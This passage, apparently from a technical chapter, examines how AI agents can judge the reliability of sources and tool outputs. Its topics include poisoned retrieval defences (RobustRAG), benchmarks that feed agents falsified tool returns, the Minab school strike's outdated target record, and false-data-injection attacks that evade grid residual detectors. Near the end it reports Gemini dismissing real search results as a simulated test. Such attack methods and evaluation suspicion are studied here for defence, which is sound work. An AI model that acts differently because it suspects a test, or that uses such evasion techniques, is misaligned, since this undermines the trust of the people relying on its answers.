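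The safest way to measure each source's reliability is an audit, in which someone checks a sample of its records against the facts. Where nobody can do that, software can estimate reliability from the records themselves. It takes a majority vote on every item, scores each source by how often it matched the result, uses those scores as weights in the next vote, and repeats until the answers stop changing. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published an early version in 1979, for reconciling the different answers that clinicians had recorded from the same patients.

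Scoring sources by how often they agree with the majority can go badly wrong when sources copy one another. If three of five websites repeat the same false figures, they will form the majority, receive high reliability scores, and have even more influence in the next round, while the two accurate sites will appear unreliable.

### Detecting copies

In 2009, Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava described a way to detect such copying without observing it directly. Two good sources will agree on most things because both are right, so a shared true value is weak evidence of copying, and a shared false value is much stronger evidence. A teacher uses similar reasoning when two pupils give the same strange wrong answer.

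To see how much more informative it is, we can compare an independent second source with one that copies the first source on half of all items, keeping the 2% error rate and the ten equally likely wrong values.

| Result for one item | Chance if independent (%) | Chance if half copied (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the true value | 96.04 | 97.02 | 1.01 |
| Both give the same false value | 0.004 | 1.002 | 250 |
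| The two differ | 3.956 | 1.978 | 0.5 |

Each shared false value multiplies the odds that the second source is a copy by about 250. If the initial chance of copying was one in a thousand, two shared errors would raise the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour. The harness could then count the two sources as one, or give the second less weight.

The calculation needs a history of items whose true values are known, and an agent in the middle of a task seldom has one. A company can do this calculation in advance for databases that its agents use every day. For web pages it has never seen, an agent has to rely on cruder signs, such as identical sentences or a credit to the same news agency. Popular misconceptions are also a problem, because independent writers may all repeat them.

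### Reading documents separately

When an agent's web search returns ten pages, the harness usually puts them all into the model's context together, where one persuasive page can outweigh the other nine. RobustRAG, a design that Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, has the model answer the question once for each page, without seeing the others, and then aggregates the answers. A false page can therefore corrupt only one of the ten answers.

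This makes a guarantee possible. Suppose the leading answer has $n_1$ votes, the runner-up has $n_2$, and at most $k'$ of the pages are false. In the worst case, every false page voted for the leader and an honest page in its place would have voted for the runner-up. Correcting them all would leave $n_1 - k'$ votes against $n_2 + k'$, so the leader still wins if

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2k'$$

If eight of ten pages support one answer, one supports another and one gives no answer, the margin is seven, so three or fewer false pages could not have changed the result. This holds whatever the false pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

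Longer answers can't be counted so easily, since two correct explanations may use different words. RobustRAG has two methods for them. One collects the keywords from the separate answers, discards those that too few answers contain, and has the model write a reply from the rest. The other builds the reply one token at a time by combining the probabilities the model assigns after reading each page separately. If no token has a clear lead, it uses the model's own prediction without any pages. ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 successor, looks for contradictions between pages and keeps a large set of pages that don't contradict each other, favoring those the search engine ranked higher.

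A certified answer is one that the false pages didn't change, but it may still be wrong if the honest pages are mistaken. The guarantee also depends on $k'$, the number of false pages the operator allows for, which is an assumption the system can't test. If eight of the ten pages reprint the same false press release, the false answer leads by at least six votes, and an operator who had allowed for only two false pages would get a certificate for it. In Yang and colleagues' search experiment, every result supported the same planted answer, so reading the pages separately would have made the falsehood look unanimous.

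The design is also less suited to questions that require combining information from several pages. If one page gives an author's birthplace and another gives that town's population, neither page alone has enough information to answer a question about the population of the author's birthplace. The design also requires running a model ten times instead of once.

### False answers from correct tables

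Agents that analyse data can often check a tool's result against a second source, the rows from which the tool computed it. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested whether they do. In their benchmark, ToxicBench, an agent answers a question about a small table, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program lets the tool run normally and then changes the result before the agent sees it, but the table stays correct. For example, the tool finds that Store B had the highest revenue, at 450,000 dollars, but the agent reads the same amount next to Store A.

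Some of the changes alter numbers, for instance by scaling a total or using the wrong denominator in a rate. Others alter what the numbers refer to, by swapping two labels or giving an outdated description of a column. The table shows the results, in per cent, for a GPT model on 118 tasks in three software frameworks for building agents. The last column gives the share of runs receiving a false return in which the agent adopted the false answer without checking it or remarking that something was wrong.

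| Framework | Success, correct returns | Success, false returns | Runs that received a false return | Adopted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99 | 67 | 86 | 38 |
| smolagents | 98 | 59 | 74 | 53 |
| AutoGen | 92 | 66 | 86 | 27 |

Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. It would probably have fallen further if every run had received a false return, but some agents never made the kind of tool call the program was configured to change.

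On a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks, false returns lowered the share solved by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 99% to 78%, by GPT-5.4-mini from 99% to 49% and by Qwen3.6-35B from 86% to 53%, averaged over the three frameworks. Results also varied by framework. With false returns, Claude Sonnet solved 68% of these tasks in LangGraph and 85% in smolagents.

Agents checked some kinds of error much more often than others. They looked for further evidence in 67% of runs with an outdated column description, but in only 21% of runs with a swapped label. A swapped label leaves the amount looking normal. In one task, the correct result was a change of −0.145 in a trial's treatment group, and the false return gave −0.145 for the control group. The number itself gave no sign of the error, so an agent had to go back to the rows to see which group the number belonged to.

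### A plain second attempt

Tao and Yin then compared four arrangements with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks. The program changed only the first suitable return in each run, and everything the agent read afterwards was correct. The three arrangements with a second attempt always submitted the second answer.

| Arrangement | What the second attempt starts from | Success with a false return (%) |
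|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 89 |
| Plain second attempt | The question alone | 100 |
| Verification | The first answer, marked as untrusted, and an instruction to check it against the table | 90 |
| Verification with a checklist | The same, with reminders in both attempts about units, filters, labels and so on | 97 |

The plain second attempt did at least as well as the explicit checks, possibly because an agent that has seen a wrong answer stays close to it even when told not to trust it. But part of the gap comes from the automatic scoring. Two people read the runs for a sample of 20 tasks and judged both the plain second attempt and the verification arrangement correct on all 20, while the automatic scoring had marked the verification arrangement correct on only 16. It is therefore safer to conclude that instructions to verify added nothing here than that they did harm.

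The experiment's design also favored second attempts, because the fault always occurred during the first attempt and the system always submitted the answer from the second. In practice, a temporary fault is as likely to occur during the second attempt, and then this rule would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A company would do better to compare the two answers and investigate when they differ.

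### When the check is corrupted too

A temporary fault is easier to deal with than a broken tool or a false database entry, which will usually give the same wrong answer again. To imitate these persistent faults, Tao and Yin gave each suitable return a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of corruption, including returns that an agent requested as a check. In 101 of 1,572 runs with two attempts each, an agent gathered fresh evidence and still adopted the false answer.

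In most of these 101 cases, the agent failed because its checks returned nothing that could have corrected the mistake, not because it was stubborn. In 78 of them, every relevant check had also come back corrupted, so the agent had looked for evidence and found the same falsehood again. The other 23 included at least one correct return, but the software could find the right answer in only one of those returns.

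A more tightly controlled test isolated this effect using 24 questions about three public datasets (penguins, car fuel economy and bicycle hire). Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question from a false tool return and got all 24 wrong. It then got a second chance, twice for each question, under one of two policies. A retry started from the question alone, while a review started from the full record of the failed attempt. Under both policies, the harness supplied one new tool return, either correct or corrupted.

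| Second chance | Right answers, correct evidence | Right answers, corrupted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Review | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

In the one failed review, the agent kept requesting pages of raw data until it ran out of steps, but it didn't adopt the false number. The results depended almost entirely on the quality of the new evidence rather than on whether the agent retried or reviewed.

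Even the agents with corrupted evidence could have found the truth. The program falsified only one calculation, so the raw rows and other calculations remained correct. An agent with a false average could have asked for the sum and the count and divided one by the other. All the agents had a warning that tool outputs might be inaccurate, and they had unused requests. Yet in all 96 runs with corrupted evidence, the agent looked at nothing beyond the one return the harness had supplied.

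Tao and Yin distinguish three ways a check can be independent. It can avoid copying the earlier return, involve a new action, such as another calculation, or draw on a different upstream source. The checks they counted in ToxicBench had to meet the first two conditions. None of the benchmark's tasks offers the third, because every available check relies on the same table. Recomputing an average from the raw rows can therefore reveal a calculator error, but not a wrong number that a clerk typed into those rows.

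When an assistant calls the same broken tool again, $\varphi$ in the earlier arithmetic is close to 1, so the second call catches almost no errors. Going back to the raw rows removes the errors that the tool introduced, but not those already in the table. Only a separately gathered record can expose those.

ToxicBench tables typically have four to six rows, and Tao and Yin invented the errors in them. In a real database with millions of rows, an agent couldn't read all the data and would depend even more on its tools.

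### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American targeting data still listed it as a military site. The US military used AI software to choose targets that day, but nobody has shown that an AI agent read that record and acted on it. The strike shows that many checks can fail together when they all rely on one outdated record.

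Outsiders can examine the evidence for some of the facts. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the school had a painted sports field and had been online for years. Weapons experts judged the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to be using in this war. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that on 19 May the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

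Most of the explanation of how it happened comes from unnamed officials. News reports of a preliminary military inquiry, which Just Security summarises, trace the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's entry for the building classed it as part of the base, and Central Command officers used that entry to draw up coordinates without checking whether it was current.

An intelligence analyst had recorded in 2019 that the site looked different, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years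 behind schedule.

The note was the second source the planners needed, because its writer had looked at the site and not at the database. The actual reviews were much weaker evidence. A reviewer who first reads an entry saying "military" and then sees a building inside the outline of a base has little reason to object. Just Security makes the same point about the lawyers who must approve targets: a legal review based on the outdated entry could not have revealed that it was outdated. Ten such reviews would share nearly all their errors with the database and with one another.

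A separate team might have supplied independent evidence. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

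### People or software

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former military officials who blamed the people who build and review target lists. They said the naval base was a fixed target, probably on a list the military had compiled over decades. AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. People would also have reviewed the list in the one or two days before the strike, but they could easily have missed the new walls if they didn't compare new satellite images with old ones. On this view, more automation might have prevented the deaths, since an internet search would have turned up the school.

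Later reports describe a larger role for the software. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They said some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The system had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes.

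The two accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and the software then quickly passed it to other people who believed it. The former officials are probably right that a computer could have spotted the school, but it would have had to check something other than the target database. Software that reads the same entry as the human reviewers adds speed but not a second source. Just Security warns that such software may even make an old error more convincing by presenting it as the result of confident analysis.

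Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June, according to The Next Web, that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Published accounts conflict on what Claude did in the wider campaign. The Decoder writes that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

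Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges. He said AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error, and he thinks that asking whether a human or a machine decided misses the main risk.

### Counting the dead

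The casualty figures are hard to combine, even though many sources report them. In March the Iranian authorities said that 168 people had died, according to Amnesty International (2026). The local prosecutor's figure is 156, including 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Among American publications, WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives a total of at least 165, and Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) gives at least 175.

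A majority vote among these figures would make little sense because several of them probably come from the same early Iranian announcements, and an internet blackout made independent counting difficult. The UN mission's figure deserves more weight because it came later and from investigators outside both governments, although it differs from the prosecutor's by only one. Many outlets also call the building a girls' school, but the breakdown Iran's judiciary published in March listed 66 boys and 54 girls among the dead. Counting the outlets that repeat the description can't resolve that conflict.

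### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, when O'Connor reported on the war. An official quoted by KEYT said that an independent investigation had reached Central Command in April and that the findings were delayed because failures going back years had to be examined. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

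The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the base had gone astray (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026) and concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself. That fits the database explanation, in which planners chose the building because they believed it was military. The mission also found that US forces had acted recklessly before the strike, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

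The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now want software to automatically compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a human reviewer. This would very likely have worked for Minab, since the people who put the school on public maps did not get their information from an American database. But an enemy could label an arms depot as a school on a public map and fool a military that trusted the map outright, so a conflict between the map and the database should lead somebody to look at the site again.

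## Detecting implausible records

An agent often can't reach a second source in time to check a record against it, but it may still be able to tell that the record is unlikely to be true. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes two ways that security software flags suspicious activity on a computer network. Policy detection looks for things that somebody has ruled out in advance, and anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect. Both methods also work on the records an agent reads.

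### Rules, histories and related quantities

The easiest checks to run are rules about a record's form. An amount must be a number, a date must exist, and a percentage of votes must lie between 0 and 100. In an IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, two check digits are calculated from all the other characters, so software that repeats the calculation will catch any single mistyped digit. This helps when a new supplier's account number is mistyped, which the agent would otherwise have no way to notice. It doesn't help against a criminal, who supplies a real account with correct check digits.

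A range rule could stop the invoice for 48,000, for example by blocking any payment above 10,000. But if the company also pays its landlord 60,000 a quarter, a single limit for all payments has to be higher than that, and the invoice passes. The better comparison is with the supplier's own history. Suppose its last five invoices were for 455, 470, 480, 490 and 505. Their mean $\bar{y}$ is 480 and their standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely they spread, is about 19. A new amount $y$ then gets the score

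$$u = \frac{y - \bar{y}}{s}$$

The invoice for 48,000 scores about 2,500. With the common threshold of 3, the harness would hold anything below 423 or above 537.

If the company pays the invoice anyway and stores it, the mean rises to 8,400 and the standard deviation to about 19,400, so a second invoice for 48,000 would score only 2 and pass. The median, the middle value, moves only from 480 to 485. Well-designed detectors therefore use the median instead of the mean, along with a measure of spread that one extreme value can't inflate.

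The numerical difference between two account numbers, such as 7731 and 2210, is meaningless, so a detector can only check whether the company has paid an account before. It will therefore raise a false alarm whenever an honest supplier changes banks.

A system can also check a record against related quantities, even when the supplier has no history. If the company ordered eight hours of work at 60 an hour, an invoice for 48,000 contradicts the order. Accountants routinely compare an invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. The Bithumb error would probably have failed a similar test, since 620,000 bitcoins is about 3% of all the bitcoins that can ever exist. A rule comparing the total credited with the exchange's own holdings should have blocked it.

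### The residual test

Electricity grids have the most developed version of this idea. A control centre needs to know the state of the whole grid, but it can't measure every quantity directly and some of its meters are always slightly wrong. It therefore collects more readings than it has unknowns and looks for the state that fits them best. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out the standard method in its simplified, linear form:

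$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $x$ is a list of the $n$ unknown quantities, $z$ is a list of the $m$ meter readings, and $e$ is the meters' errors. The matrix $H$ follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. It gives the readings that perfect meters would show for any state. The control centre's estimate of the state is

$$\hat{x} = (H^{\top} W H)^{-1} H^{\top} W z$$

where $W$ gives precise meters more weight than imprecise ones. The vector $H\hat{x}$ then contains the readings that the estimated state implies, and the difference between these and the actual readings is the residual. An alarm sounds if the residual is larger than a threshold $\tau$:

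$$\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert > \tau$$

Engineers can choose $\tau$ based on the false alarm rate they will accept. If the meters' errors are independent and normally distributed, and each residual is divided by its meter's standard deviation, the sum of the squared residuals follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom. This distribution gives the probability that noise alone will push the residual past any given threshold.

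A very small grid is enough to show how the test works. One line splits into two branches, with a meter on each branch and a third on the line before the split. The two unknowns are the branch flows, and the third meter should show their sum:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table leaves out noise and treats the three meters as equally precise.

| Readings | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Total | Estimated branch flows | Residual |
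|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 and 20 | 0 |
| Total falsified | 30 | 20 | 80 | 40 and 30 | 17.3 |
| Branch 1 and total falsified together | 60 | 20 | 80 | 60 and 20 | 0 |

In the second row the readings don't add up, so the alarm sounds. But each reading is 10 away from its estimated value, so the test can't show which meter is at fault. Larger grids have more spare meters, and engineers long dealt with bad readings in them by discarding the reading with the largest scaled residual and estimating again. According to Liu and colleagues, this works well for unrelated errors, but several related errors can make a good meter look like the worst one.

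### False readings that fit together

The third row of the table is an instance of the paper's main result. Suppose an attacker picks any change $c$ to the estimated state and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^{\top} W H)^{-1} H^{\top} W (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

because the matrices in front of $c$ cancel. The new residual is therefore

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

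The residual is the same with the false data as without it, so no choice of the threshold $\tau$ can distinguish the two cases. In the table, $c$ is 30 on the first branch and 0 on the second, which makes $a$ equal to 30, 0 and 30. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) points out that the chance of an alarm is no greater than the ordinary false-alarm rate.

Such an attack requires knowledge of $H$ and control of the right meters, which Liu and colleagues acknowledged are strong requirements. But the number of meters can be small. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually set one chosen unknown to a false value by altering 10 of them.

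Later work weakened the first requirement. Real grids carry alternating current, which makes their equations nonlinear. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the residual as the distance between the received readings and the set of all physically possible readings. False readings that are close enough to that set pass the check, however the attacker produced them. In simulations of six grids, Xiao and Weng generated such readings from past data and the general form of the power equations, without a detailed model of the particular grid.

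A detector can therefore catch only records that violate its own model. If the model requires three numbers to add up, false numbers that add up will pass. This can happen without an attacker, for example if a fault causes the control centre to receive a complete set of readings from an hour ago. Those readings satisfied the equation when they were taken, so the residual stays small. Similarly, a forged invoice for 480 with only the account number changed would pass every test of amount and arithmetic described above.

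Protecting some of the readings limits what an attacker can do. If nobody can tamper with the meter for the total, a hidden falsification must offset any increase on one branch with an equal decrease on the other. If two of the three meters are secure, $c$ must be zero, so no hidden falsification is possible. A company can similarly take one number in a transaction, such as the amount on the original order, from a source that the supplier's file can't affect.

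### When most alarms are false

A detector that does notice something wrong may still be of little use, because correct records vastly outnumber false ones. Suppose that one record in 1,000 is false. A detector catches 95% of the false records and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct ones. The probability that a record is false, given an alarm, is

$$P(\text{record false} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.019$$

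If 100 of 100,000 records are false, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the correct records would raise 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. Only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Catching every false record would barely change that share, but flagging only 0.1% of correct records would raise it to nearly half.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection software. He imagined a small office network that logs a million events a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten of them. Even if the software missed nothing, it would have to raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 events for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, only 2% would be real, and he expected that people would stop responding. In a footnote, he mentions the old advice to get past burglar alarms in the daytime, when the staff are used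 to hearing them go off for nothing.

A company will waste far less staff time if it runs a detector only on changes that are more likely to be fraudulent, such as changes of bank details requested by phone, rather than on every record. If one in twenty of those changes is fraudulent, half of the same detector's alarms about them will be real. Requiring two detectors to agree also helps. If each has the rates above and their mistakes are independent, about 27% of their joint alarms on ordinary records are real, although together they catch only 90% of the false records. Two detectors that both look at the amount would tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring them to agree would help much less.

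### A language model as the detector

A conventional detector relies on rules that someone wrote in advance. A language model has learned many relations that nobody would think to list, such as that a quadratic equation usually has two solutions. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) tested how well Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 use such knowledge to catch a faulty mathematics tool.

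The models solved 31 problems in arithmetic, algebra, number theory and calculus. In the corrupted runs, a hidden program replaced one tool return with a plausible wrong one. The experiment compared four policies. Under the first, the agent worked on the problem and answered with no added check. Under mandatory reflection, the harness intercepted the agent's first answer and prompted the agent to check its reasoning, tool use and result before submitting again. The third policy let the agent ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result without seeing the earlier work. The fourth let the agent use a tool that checked results by a different mathematical route, such as substituting a solution back into the equation. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

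| Policy | Haiku, correct returns | Haiku, one false return | Sonnet, correct returns | Sonnet, one false return | False distrust, each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 100 | 72.4 | 100 | 81.5 | – |
| Mandatory reflection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.2 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 96.7 | 79.3 | 100 | 80.0 | 0 |
| Optional structural check | 96.6 | 79.3 | 100 | 84.6 | 0 |

False distrust is the share of runs with correct returns in which the agent flagged one of them as wrong. The optional checks barely improved on no verification, mostly because the agents seldom used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 corrupted runs and the structural checker in 19 of 55, and the final answer was right in all but one of the runs where they called either. The agents could also check a result in other ways, such as repeating the calculation. Agents with the optional reviewer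 made some kind of check in 37 of the 54 corrupted runs and got the right answer in all of them, compared with 6 of the 17 runs where they made no check.

The models caught some of the errors through sound mathematical reasoning. Haiku received only one root of a quadratic, 8, noted that such equations typically have two solutions, and found the missing root, 3. Sonnet received 88/5 as the value of $2x^2 - 2$ at $x = 3$, worked out that it should be 16, and called the tool again.

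The perfect score for mandatory reflection probably won't carry over to harder work. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi note that the problems are easy enough to do in one's head, so the agents could check the tool's results against their own reliable answers. The program also corrupted only one tool result per run. In 11 of the 55 corrupted runs with mandatory reflection, the agent just repeated the same call and received the true value. A persistently broken tool, like some of those in Tao and Yin's experiments, would have given the same false answer again.

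The 3.2% rate of false distrust is one run in 31 for each model, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Even at 3.2%, false objections would far outnumber correct ones in ordinary use. If one return in 1,000 is false and reflection catches them all, about 97% of the agent's objections would be to correct returns. In this experiment those objections did no harm, because the agent recalculated and reached the same answer. An agent that rejected a supplier's correct bank details would have no such quick way to discover its mistake. The optional checks produced no false distrust, but that may only reflect how rarely the agents used them.

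### Swapped labels and old values

A magnitude test can't catch swapped labels, because the amounts don't change. To flag that a tool has swapped the names of two shops, a detector needs information about the shops, for example that one has always sold less than half as much as the other.

Tao and Yin's experiments show that agents also miss errors a magnitude test could catch. Averaged over nine combinations of model and software framework, agents solved only 50% of tasks when the tool multiplied a total or an average by some factor, compared with 59% when it swapped labels, 65% with an outdated description of the data, and 96% when it exchanged the meanings of two columns. The tasks differed between these groups, so the figures are only a rough guide to which errors are hardest.

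A test based on history rates stale values as more plausible than correct new ones. Suppose the supplier raises its usual charge from 480 to 620. An outdated price list that still shows 480 matches past invoices exactly and scores 0, while the new, correct invoice scores more than 7 and the harness holds it. Any detector that treats past values as normal will flag correct records of a change in this way.

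### True records that look false

What a language model treats as normal comes largely from its training data, which ends at its knowledge cutoff, so everything that has happened since is at least slightly unexpected. *ClashEval* and the tests by Yang and colleagues measured how readily models accept falsehoods of varying plausibility. The opposite failure, rejecting a true record because it seems unlikely, has been studied less but has produced some conspicuous cases.

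On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity said such sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

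Wired attributed the errors to the models' knowledge cutoffs (September 2024 for ChatGPT). CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, though its underlying model had almost certainly not changed. On this account, ChatGPT failed because it didn't search. Perplexity's spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used fewer resources on it. If so, an automatic plausibility check helped cause the mistake by limiting the work that would have shown the event was real.

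The researcher Andrej Karpathy ran into a more stubborn case in late 2025 while trying out Google's Gemini 3, which insisted that it was still 2024. When he showed it news articles and images from 2025, it dismissed them as fabricated and accused him of trying to trick it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at the time, and that it accepted the date and apologised once it could search.

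An offline model can't look up today's date, but it could estimate it. People always use a model after its training data ends, often for a year or more. A model whose data stops in 2024 should therefore treat 2025 or later as the likely year, and articles dated 2025 as further evidence for that.

Models don't seem to reason this way by default. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested which year models treat as the present, both by asking them directly and by observing the verb tense they used. Both methods placed the present within a year of the end of the data used in the later stages of training. Further training on a shifted date easily changed the year models gave when asked, but it moved the year implied by their verb tenses to the intended one in only one of eight models. Putting today's date in an agent's instructions takes little effort and is surely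 worthwhile, but a model that can state the right date may still treat recent events as if they were in the future.

Many models also underestimate how recent their own knowledge is. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while its developer gives January 2025. A model that relies on its own estimate may wrongly conclude that it couldn't know about an event between the two dates.

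### How often models reject true news

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) offers the most direct measurement of whether models can spot a false record. It studies systems that forecast share prices and other events from recent news, and an attacker who publishes one invented article. Zhang and Stadie showed four models 975 passages, one in five of them fabricated. The models saw the passages one at a time, along with the date, and were asked whether each was fabricated.

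| Model | Real news called fabricated (%) | Inventions caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.1 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.7 | 100 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9 | 91.8 |
| Average | 45.7 | 97.9 |

The models flagged nearly every fabricated passage, but they also flagged almost half of the real news. All the events happened after the models' training cutoffs, so the models had no knowledge to check them against. If only one passage in 1,000 were fabricated, about one in 470 flagged passages would actually be fabricated.

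The models had some ability to tell fabricated passages from genuine ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. They could judge which passage was the most suspicious, but not how suspicious a passage has to be before it is more likely false than true. That threshold depends on how common fabrications are, which can't be learned from the passage itself. An operator might do better by having a model rank records and sending only the most doubtful to a person.

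Zhang and Stadie also used the models' verdicts to filter out suspect passages before the forecast. The filter reduced the share of opposing forecasts that the invented article reversed from 74% to 23%, not far above the 17% that changed when the researchers reran the system with no invented article. But it also discarded 34% of ordinary genuine passages and 47% of fresh genuine articles. When there was no attack, the filter changed 27% of decisions, compared with 18% for a plain rerun.

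The filter removed a subtler forgery, a real article with one fact altered, only 35% of the time. The altered article reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. As with the falsified meters, most of what the detector examined was true and therefore consistent.

When the same models were asked to forecast, their written reasoning doubted the invented news event in only 4% to 6% of forecasts. A model can thus be far too suspicious when asked whether a passage is fake and far too trusting when asked to use it. Neither rate measures the model's general scepticism, so a company would have to test the exact question its agent will face.

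Models can also wrongly flag some kinds of true record more often than others. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) compared how often four models called genuine articles fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 did so more often for celebrity stories than for hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the stories in a more sober style made little consistent difference. In some errors, the models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news roughly halved its false alarms, but the same instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

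Models can also mistake genuine records of rare events for false ones. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a model that labelled a genuine video of a construction accident as fake because it rated the injury as highly improbable. In other cases, the model classified an event as fabricated because a search found no reports of it, although the event might have happened somewhere with little news coverage in English.

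How much a surprising record deserves belief depends on its source as well as on the event. If $p$ is the probability of the event before anyone reports it, the odds that a report is true are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{event happened})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{event did not happen})}$$

Suppose an event has a probability of one in 10,000, and any news source would certainly report it if it happened. If a careful news agency would report it falsely only once in a million times, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the agency's report is true. If an anonymous website would report it falsely once in 1,000 times, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the website's report is false. A model that judges only the content would have to treat both reports alike.

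### Reading oddities as a test

Models can also explain away a surprising record as part of a test. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, when the model did have access to web search. Asked about an event involving the American vice president, the model concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled future scenarios. It treated the stated date, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. Another user's post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes the model treating a non-fiction newsletter about AI as fiction while editing it.

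This suspicion seems to have had little effect on the answers. According to the first post, Gemini nearly always gave a reasonable reply eventually, after spending a lot of time and text on its hypothetical. But an agent that treats true records as part of a story has no particular reason to check them, and it might treat false ones the same way.

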